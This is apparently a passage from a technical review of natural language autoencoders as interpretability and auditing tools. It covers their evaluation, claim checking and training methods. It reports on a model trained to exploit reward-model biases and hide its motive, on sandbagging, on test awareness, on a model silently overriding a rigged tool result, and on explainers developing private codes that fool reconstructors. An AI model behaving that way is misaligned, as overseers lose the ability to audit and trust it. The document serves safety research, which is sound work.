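Lek and colleagues took activations from ten positions in each document. Suppose they had pooled all the activations and put a random tenth of them in the test set. Each test activation would have nine siblings from the same document. If m is the number of positions per document and q is the share of activations in the test set, the probability that none of the siblings are in the training set is about

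q^(m − 1) = 0.1⁹

or one in a billion. On average, about eight of the nine siblings would be in the training set. Even if half of all activations went into the test set, only about one test activation in 500 would have no sibling in training.

A random split can put activations from the same passage in both the training and test sets, and their labels overlap. If the explainer has trained on eight labels for the passage about the Korean purge, and several mention 1519, it can recognise the passage from a ninth activation and write "1519" again. The year would count as correct even if the activation doesn't contain it. The split can therefore hide the guessing that the labels encourage, which would show up again on activations from new documents.

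Splitting by document, as Lek and colleagues did, prevents this unless the documents themselves are nearly identical. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues encountered this problem in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Many WildChat prompts come from programs that fill in the same template. The researchers grouped prompts that began with the same 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. They also removed 286 of their 5,000 evaluation prompts because these appeared in their training data. A stricter rule would put each group of similar prompts entirely in one set.

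Siblings also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. If the scores of two activations from one document have a correlation of ρ, then n activations are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten positions per document and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 activations are worth about 1,800. Researchers should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole documents.

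### Anthropic's five evaluations

A good score on new documents from the same source doesn't show that an explainer is useful for new tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their explainers for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should encode. A language model tries to solve each task from the explanations. The tasks cover:

- properties of a passage, as in ordinary classification questions
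- the passage's true continuation
- traits of a user that the conversation implies, such as gender or occupation
- hints in multiple-choice questions, for example whether a small square marks right or wrong answers
- sandbagging, or deliberately giving a poor answer, where the explanation should reveal whether ethical concern was the reason

The labelling prompt covers genre, register and whatever helps to predict the next words, so an explainer that imitates Opus's labels well should also do well on the first two tasks. The other three test generalisation more, because the prompt doesn't cover users' traits, the meaning of hints or an assistant's motives.

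All three explainers improved during reinforcement learning, though some gains were small. On classification, the explainer for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the gain may be this small because the activation lacks the remaining information, the evaluation is noisy, or some information is hard to put into words.

A three-point gain is also hard to measure. With 1,000 independent questions at each checkpoint, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, though using the same questions at both would reduce it. Even if the whole gain is real, the explainer could already answer most of these questions after learning from the labels.

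A language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tasks, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution. That score would still be useful as an upper reference point, with the score for no explanation as the lower one. The explainer then recovers this share of what a reader could learn from the text:

(score with explanation − score without) / (score with full text − score without)

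Suppose the reader scores 40% without an explanation and 95% with the full text. An explainer that raises the score to 83% recovers 78% of the difference, and one that raises it to 86% recovers 84%. If the reader scored only 87% with the full text, the same two explainers would recover 91% and 98%, leaving little room for improvement.

### The released open models

Lek and colleagues tested Anthropic's released explainers on their own versions of some of these tasks. The classification score is the average accuracy over 12 tasks, each with 2 to 14 possible answers. In the continuation task, the reader chooses from ten 32-token candidates. A third task is to predict whether the target model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

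| Target model | Classification | Continuation | Response behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1 |

Lek and colleagues report that the Claude explainers scored about 78 to 86% on classification and 93 to 98% on continuation, so the results are similar across very different target models. The method is therefore unlikely to work only for Claude. However, the two sets of questions differ because Anthropic has not released its evaluation code.

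The scores for response behaviour are macro-F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score is high only if the reader finds most cases of a class and most of its guesses for that class are right. Macro-F1 is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, weighted equally, so poor results on one rare class can lower it considerably. This may have happened with Llama-3.3-70B, since the task has only 248 examples.

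The response-behaviour activation comes from the first token of the model's reply, which may already be a word such as "Sorry". A good score therefore shows that the explanation conveys how the reply begins, which is easier than predicting the model's decision from the request alone.

This task also gives a rough test of whether explainers generalise from web pages to conversations. Lek and colleagues trained their explainers only on web documents, whereas half of the activations in Anthropic's reinforcement learning for the open models came from chats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two explainers scored almost the same on classification, but on response behaviour Anthropic's scored 82.7 and Lek and colleagues' scored 74.9. Training on chats could explain this gap. But the gap was only one point for Gemma-3-12B, and with so few examples, the larger gap for Qwen may be partly chance.

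### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The answers to most of these questions are in the text, so the labelling model could have included many of them in its labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test where the answer was in neither the labels nor the conversation, using the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models.

Those researchers had first trained this model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

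An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, it had to establish in its report that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA only on generic text, without any of the synthetic documents. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read explanations of activations throughout the reply, and found some that described this behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Such descriptions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

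Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA made success at least four times as likely, but most audits still failed. If runs were independent and succeeded 13% of the time, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise which report was correct.

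The NLA's benefit depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the pretraining corpus, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. Agents that could search all the training data concentrated on the later stages, where they expected misalignment to originate, and the NLA raised their success rate. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found, so it mainly helped them connect a behaviour to its cause.

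A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same generic data didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. In earlier work, an SAE helped auditors only when its training data included the synthetic documents. The NLA succeeded without training on those documents, which is the strongest evidence that an explainer can mention something absent from both its labels and the text it reads.

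However, the explainer was a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this latent knowledge. Whether a correct clue came from the activation or from the explainer's weights may not matter to an auditor, but it does affect the claim that explainers read activations. An explainer that reports the biases from its weights might do so even when the target isn't acting on them.

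A better control would start the explainer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and give it activations from the misaligned version. This should be feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explainers seem to transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, although the researchers did not study this carefully. If such an explainer mentioned the invented study, that information could not have come from its own weights. Failure to mention the study would be less informative, because the explainer might detect something unusual but be unable to name it.

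Knowledge of the answer also influenced the set-up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer missed the concept, so someone auditing an unfamiliar model could easily choose the wrong layer. The researchers also changed the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change is reasonable because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but it favours agents that can read those internals.

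They chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the misaligned model, so it couldn't answer from memory.

### Predicting what would change a model's behaviour

The misaligned model had acquired its motive through special training, but auditors also want to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explainers help with this, using a collection of unexpected behaviours in models that nobody had modified to produce them. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three researchers had worked on the NLA paper, so they were testing their own methods.

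The CHIVE pipeline starts by collecting 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in them and writes a yes/no question that defines it. An agent then makes various edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses for each edit and checks how much the rate of the behaviour changes. In a separate final step, Opus 4.6 judges how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

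In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the real range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between makes the labels more reliable, because the difference between two rates based on 30 responses each can have a standard error of about 13 points. A model wrote the description of each edit without access to the results,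 so that the wording couldn't reveal the answer.

A predictor then received the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could call an interpretability tool up to five times. With the NLA, each call returned explanations for up to 32 token positions. The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

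The score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

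None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. The GPT and Gemini results make it unlikely that the outcome depends on using Claude models to both create and judge the claims. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls, more token positions and better prompts, but found no improvement. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B.

The explanations did influence the predictors. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The explanations contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

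In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the explanations described generating examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and its estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

Errors like this roughly cancelled out the benefits. When Opus used the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The explanations mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

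Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in 479 true claims. The explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they explicitly connected the two for only three claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001, because most of what the explanations revealed was already apparent from the text.

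This is expected from an explainer trained to describe single activations. An activation may encode the parameter names and the incorrect range without encoding that one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that activations may contain the connection and current tools may fail to report it.

### Why the audit succeeded and the predictions did not

The two results are compatible. In the misaligned Haiku model, the important clue was a concept that had no obvious place in the conversation. An auditor would immediately notice a mention of reward models in a recipe chat. For the behaviours in CHIVE, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so mentioning it didn't set it apart from the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation.

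NLAs might still help researchers form hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this helps much with explaining a specific behaviour. They took four case studies from the NLA paper, including the unexpected switches to Russian and other languages, and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Both models had finished training before the paper appeared, so their training data couldn't have included its conclusions. In every case, the cause the NLA suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

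This test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included clues. It also doesn't cover using NLAs to scan many conversations for something unusual, where there is no known behaviour to describe. But it shows that researchers might have found an NLA's correct hypothesis without the NLA.

CHIVE covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone with access to the model can test such an edit, so these cases don't require an explainer. The hope is that success on them would make explainers more credible where no such experiment is available, for instance when a model may suspect it is being tested but not say so. Explainers showed no benefit on CHIVE, which doesn't prove that they fail where no such experiment is available, but leaves less reason to trust them there without other evidence.

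### Training on the outcomes

The outcomes of these experiments can also serve as training labels. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, each given as text after the original conversation. They then tested it on a task the training data had not targeted, in which users described a personal dispute and gave their opinion of who was at fault. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without that opinion. The untrained model always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't.

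The improvement doesn't seem to come from Qwen's access to its own internal state. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour on held-out CHIVE claims as well as Qwen did. Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on questions about hints. That advantage may depend on their narrow task, or it may need more data to appear in a broader one.

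Karvonen and colleagues suggest training interpretability tools on this data, which could teach an explainer to report causes as well as content. Such training would also need separate test data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies CHIVE to Qwen3.6-27B with two non-overlapping sets of 2,000 prompts. Splitting by prompt matters because one prompt produces several edits that concern the same behaviour, just as one document produces several activations with overlapping labels.

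## Checking whether the explanations are true, and training for it

Someone who uses an explainer to predict a model's behaviour has to decide which of the explainer's claims to believe. Many of them are about the passage the target model was reading, and anyone who has the passage can check those.

### Claim checking

Lek and colleagues give this job to a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judge receives an explanation and the source text up to the position of the activation. It splits the explanation into separate claims and gives each one a verdict:

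- supported, if the source states or implies the claim
- contradicted, if the source is incompatible with the claim
- unsupported, if the source does neither
- not assessed, if the claim is about later text or about what the target model computes

For a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted", the judge has to quote the words in the source that justify it. The main result is the assertion risk:

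assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

Suppose the source is "Maria moved to Lisbon in 2015 and opened a bakery". The explanation claims that the text is about a woman's life (supported), that she moved to Porto (contradicted), that she trained in Paris (unsupported) and that the next sentence will name the bakery (not assessed). Two of the three assessed claims fail, so the assertion risk is 2/3. Lek and colleagues also measure how much of the explanation's text the failing claims take up, so a long invented quotation counts for more than one wrong name.

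A claim can fail this check and still reflect information in the activation. At the end of the couplet's first line, the source text didn't yet contain the word "rabbit", so a strict judge would reject the claim that the text mentions a rabbit, even though the target model had probably already prepared that rhyme. The explainer can also produce a supported claim by a lucky guess.

The judge makes mistakes too, and they matter most when few claims are true. If q is the real share of true claims, and the judge accepts a share s of the true ones and f of the false ones, the measured share is

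s · q + f · (1 − q)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a measured share of 64% corresponds to a real share of about 66%, but a measured share of 8% corresponds to only about 3%.

### How many claims fail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations on ordinary text. Haiku sorted the claims by specificity into themes (such as the text concerning Korean historical records), entities (such as a man named Jungjong) and details (such as alleged quotations). According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the source text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* also gives 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers.

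The explainers that Anthropic released for open models did worse when Lek and colleagues checked them:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The Opus explainer's corresponding failure rates are 36% for themes, 72% for entities and 76% for details, so its overall rate would match the best open model's only if nearly all its claims were about details.

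But the two studies used different judges and different texts. Some of Lek and colleagues' sources are short, such as the single sentence about Di'Jonn Grizzell's stage name. An explainer trained on web pages may invent an article around a sentence like that, which would raise the rate of unsupported claims.

### Why the trends differ

During reinforcement learning, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs but rose in those of Lek and colleagues. The rise was smaller than their headline figures suggest. Those figures are correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and a "confabulation index", which averages the growth of assertion risk and writing defects.

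Most of the growth during reinforcement learning came from writing defects, which increased in number by at least about three-quarters, while assertion risk increased by a sixth at most. Assertion risk rose by no more than about 11 percentage points and ended at 78% to 84%, so it must already have been at least about two-thirds after the warm start. Reinforcement learning therefore made the claims somewhat less reliable, but most of the unreliability was there before it began.

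The smaller target models, the different labelling model and the 150-token limit may all contribute to the remaining difference. Under a tight limit, a true general remark takes up space that could be used for a specific guess, which may help the reconstructor more.

Another possibility is that explainers come to make more specific claims, without any type of claim becoming less reliable. At Opus's success rates, the source would support 45% of an explainer's claims if half were about themes and a quarter each were about entities and details. That figure would drop to 37% if the share of themes fell to 30% and the other two rose to 35% each. Lek and colleagues' explanations did become better at distinguishing similar texts, which fits a shift towards specific claims. Reporting the trend separately for each type of claim would show whether this happened.

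### Claims about the model's thinking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their rates apply only to claims about the input. A judge can't tell from the passage whether the target model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme. Errors about the passage are a reason to doubt claims about the model's internal state, but they don't show how often those claims are wrong.

How often a claim recurs across nearby tokens may help indicate whether it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the explainer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones. But phrases that the explainer writes for almost any activation will also recur, so readers should check whether a recurring claim appears just as often for unrelated texts.

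Other methods can confirm an explanation's claim about the model's computation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's result.

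To check explanations that described the model as suspecting a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the conditions and looked at whether the explanations changed as expected. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as aware of a test if a grader found awareness in any of those explanations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate rose when the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. It fell or stayed the same in 11 evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic.

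The absolute rates mean little, because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 explanations is graded as showing awareness of being tested, which magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly found awareness in one explanation in 1,000 would mark about 5% of transcripts. The changes between conditions are better evidence that the explanations track something real. But Šekrst and Geld object that the explanations could be tracking how artificial the prompt is, or its benchmark format, rather than a belief about being tested.

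### Which words matter to the reconstructor

The reward doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so it helps to know which parts of an explanation affect it. The tests described above showed that reconstruction still works when an explanation is paraphrased but not when its content words are removed, and that deleting single claims gives noisy results.

An independent researcher tested names and general content separately and described the results on the forum LessWrong. The researcher trained an explainer for Qwen3.6-27B, and a language model judged about 90% of its specific claims unsupported. When the researcher replaced only the names, numbers and quotations in 400 explanations with others of the same category, the FVE fell by 0.219. Replacing the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was larger on Anthropic's public explainers, where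 the FVE fell by 0.394 and 0.103 respectively.

The reconstructor relied heavily on details that were mostly false. But a name often also reveals a topic. Changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" in one explanation also changed the subject from maps to payments, so the 0.89 drop in FVE on that sample doesn't show that the reconstructor needed the exact name.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto changed one claim at a time. If z is the explanation and z′ is the same explanation with a single claim changed to a false alternative, the effect of the claim is

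Δ = r̃(z) − r̃(z′)

where r̃ is the cosine score corrected for mismatched pairs. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if Δ exceeds a threshold. The word is slightly misleading, because a grounded claim need only affect the reconstruction and can still be false.

Of 1,517 specific claims from the released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These are lower bounds because, in a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time.

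The two experiments seem to conflict on whether details matter because they measured different things. The LessWrong researcher replaced all the specifics of an explanation at once. If an explanation has ten specifics and each contributes 0.02, replacing them all lowers the total by 0.20, yet none would exceed a threshold of 0.05 individually. Larger edits also have side effects. Dingeto found that when an edit changes more than the intended claim, it can make that claim seem several times as important. The reconstructor probably uses the details collectively and depends little on any single one.

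### How a false name can help

Suppose an activation encodes that a text mentions a man with an English first name, but not which name. The text says "Mike". The explainer has learned from its labels to give names, so it writes "James".

Like the lemon pie in the egg-white example, the false detail can still be a useful signal. To minimise the average squared error, the reconstructor should predict the mean of all the activations for which the explainer writes z:

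ĥ(z) = E[h | z]

The activations for which the explainer writes "James" come from texts about Mike, John, Peter and occasionally James. Their mean contains what these texts have in common, which is useful to predict. If the explainer writes "Ivan" for Russian men and "Mary" for English women, the names divide the activations into groups, and the reward depends on how similar the activations in each group are.

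If the groups account for 0.04 of a total variance of 0.50, the names raise the FVE by 0.08, even if only one name in twenty is correct. Replacing "James" with "Ivan" would lower the score, although both names are false. The phrase "an English man's name" would be just as useful and also true, but it takes more tokens and rarely appears in the labels.

The explainer and the reconstructor can also give a name a meaning unrelated to its ordinary one. They developed such private codes in all five of Dingeto's standard runs on template texts. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a slot that the target model had not yet read, so the wording can't have described the slot's real value.

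To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on these explanations. The grounded share in the slots with codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. An independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check, but it probably wouldn't expose "James", because it could also infer an English man from the name.

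### A reward that depends on more than the mean

Lek and colleagues tried to improve explanations by changing what the reconstructor has to predict. Their starting point is a limitation of the standard reward. Let H be the activation, u the reconstructor's prediction, both of length 1, and μ(z) the mean of the activations that fit the explanation z. The average error is then

E[‖H − u‖² | z] = 2 − 2 μ(z) · u

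The best prediction points in the direction of the mean μ(z) and leaves an error of 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖. This error depends on the possible activations only through their mean, so an explanation can rule out many of them without lowering the error if the mean stays the same.

Their example has four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down. But the mean of right and left is zero, just like the mean of all four, so the error is 2 with or without the explanation.

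Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a · H + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to separate it from the activation. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). With a noise level of b/a = 0.6, right and up are both plausible. The best estimate without the explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" in the explanation rules out up, so the estimate moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008.

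The reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) from −8 to 8

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about log 2, or 0.69 nats, more than an uninformative text. This is the value of halving the number of possibilities.

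Intermediate noise levels matter most for ranking competing explanations. About 96% of the variation used to rank them came from noise levels with λ between −4 and 4. When there is hardly any noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without reading the explanation, and when there is almost nothing but noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with standard training on three models:

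| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the passage. Flow-NLA was slightly worse on two models, and better on Gemma, for predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

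This is an improvement, but most of the claims still fail the check. Flow-NLA mainly prevents errors from increasing during reinforcement learning and leaves those already present after the warm start.

The mathematics also doesn't explain why false claims became less common. The new reward can distinguish between more explanations than the old one, but it still doesn't compare them with the source. If "James" reliably indicates an English man, the new reconstructor can use the name as well as the old one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

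Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, while the standard method uses the latest weights. This could have contributed to the gain, because a steadier scorer might by itself make it harder for the two models to develop private conventions. Standard training with the same averaging would show how much of the gain comes from the noise.

### Rewards based on the source text

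A more direct approach is to reward claims that agree with the source. The LessWrong researcher added a score for this to the standard reward. A program finds the names and numbers in the explanation and searches for each one in the source. If the explanation mentions "Jake" and "17", and the source contains "Jake" but not "17", the score is 0.5.

On held-out text, the score rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 training steps, while the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of ten language models chose the new explanations in 83.6% of comparisons. The panel had chosen explanations from standard reinforcement learning over those from the warm start in only 54.5%.

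The stable FVE is the most interesting result because it suggests that the reconstructor doesn't need false names and can work equally well from true ones. But the evidence is one forum post about one model, and the researcher trained on the same score used to measure success. The explainer can raise that score by naming fewer things or by repeating the last words of the text. The string search checks only whether Jake's name occurs, not whether a claim about him is true.

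*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a broader reward for a somewhat different task. Its explainer doesn't describe the passage but tries to reproduce it from the activation at its last token. The passages have at most 64 tokens. After supervised training, the explainer writes eight versions of each passage, and another model, Qwen3-32B, tries to answer questions from each version. The reward has three parts:

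- whether the version allows a correct answer about the gist
- whether it allows a correct answer about a detail
- how well its names and numbers match those in the source

The third part is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of stated items that are correct) with recall (the share of the source's items that appear):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the source contains five names and numbers. An explainer that states only one of them has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. An explainer that states five items, three of them correctly, has an F1 of 0.60. The LessWrong researcher's score would be higher for the first explainer (1) than for the second (0.6). Under F1, an explainer can't score well by saying almost nothing, but it can sometimes raise its score by guessing.

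The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of better and worse outputs. For a preferred version z⁺ and a rejected version z⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(z⁺ | h) / p₀(z⁺ | h)) − log(p(z⁻ | h) / p₀(z⁻ | h)) ] )

where p₀ is a frozen copy from before the round, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. This makes the better version more probable relative to the worse one. Fine-tuning on the better versions alone helped only marginally, so the contrast seems to matter.

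These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the explainer is built from the same model. The strongest earlier method answers questions directly from the activation:

| | Gist score | Detail score | Questions answered | Highly repetitive outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest earlier method | 0.454 | 0.531 | 100% | not applicable |
| Supervised training only | 0.415 | 0.500 | 97.1% | 0.6% |
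| One round of DPO | 0.480 | 0.541 | 95.1% | 16.3% |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.593 | 0.624 | 92.9% | 28.4% |

The explainer recovers more information, but after four rounds more than a quarter of its outputs consist largely of repeated phrases. With the larger Mistral-Small-24B, the share is more than half. Qwen3-32B scored the answers both in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from fitting the explainer to that model's scoring. Separate tests with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge make it less likely that this accounts for all of the gain. On clinical summaries, for example, the explainer's outputs contained made-up patient names far less often than those of models trained to answer questions.

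### Does this pull explanations towards the text?

Lek and colleagues seem to partly exaggerate the risk that such rewards would bias explanations away from the activation. The finished explainer never receives the source text, so if it names more people correctly on new documents, it must have recovered more names from the activation or become better at guessing. A reward for precision also trains it to leave out names that it can't recover, which the labels never did.

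The more serious problem is that a reward for agreement would have discouraged the early mentions of "Russian" in the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6. The English prompt did not support these mentions, but they were among the most useful things the explainer produced.

If researchers exempted claims about the model's thinking from the check, an explainer could avoid the penalty by rephrasing its guesses as claims of that kind. For example, it might replace "the text mentions James" with "the model is thinking of James", which helps the reconstructor just as much but which nobody can check.

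Dingeto's experience suggests this risk is real. Dingeto tried using a score for each clause to train explainers to make more claims that affect the reconstruction. The score improved, but an independent check of individual claims showed no gain. The explainers had merged and rearranged their sentences, which changed the units the score counted.

Penalising only claims that the text contradicts might be a better compromise. The reward would then penalise an explainer for calling a man James when his name is Mike in the text, but not for claiming that the author of an English prompt speaks Russian. Many invented details would therefore go unpunished. The reward would also need a test on information that is missing from the text, such as the secret words that some models learn to hint at. If an explainer became more accurate about the passage but named the secret word less often, the reward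 would have made it worse for auditing.

For now, these rewards make the most sense when the aim is to describe the passage accurately. There is no evidence that they improve the accuracy of claims about the target's thinking, and they may make such claims rarer.

### Training the target model instead

No reward can teach an explainer to report details that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto found that simple probes recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B's activations only about a third as well as they recovered the gist, and concluded that many details were missing.

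Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, therefore changes the target model. During training, small linear classifiers read its activations and have to predict content that the researchers have chosen in advance, such as whether certain words appear in the text. The target model trains on the combined loss

L_language + w · L_classifiers

so it learns to keep the chosen content readable while still predicting the next token. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and tests the activations with newly trained probes, since the original classifiers might have developed a private code of their own with the model.

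On the template texts, new explainers stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time. No private codes appeared, and the target's language-modelling loss increased by only 0.001 nats per token.

On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the results were mixed. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss increased by about 0.010 nats, raising perplexity by roughly 1%, though the estimate is compatible with no increase. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, raising perplexity by 15% to 22%.

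New explainers for Pythia stated the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly zero without RECAP. They still fail to report much of what a probe can read.

The probes may therefore be the more useful result, because they can check the explainer. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations so that they contained false claims but still scored well on reconstruction. The edits removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for false claims. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model scored 0.51, about chance.

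RECAP requires further training of the target model, so it can't help when the model's weights must stay fixed. It also works only for content that someone has chosen in advance and can label. Labeling whether a model suspects it is being tested is harder than labeling whether a word appears in a text, and a probe trained on uncertain labels of that suspicion would need the same kind of independent evidence as the explainer it was supposed to check.
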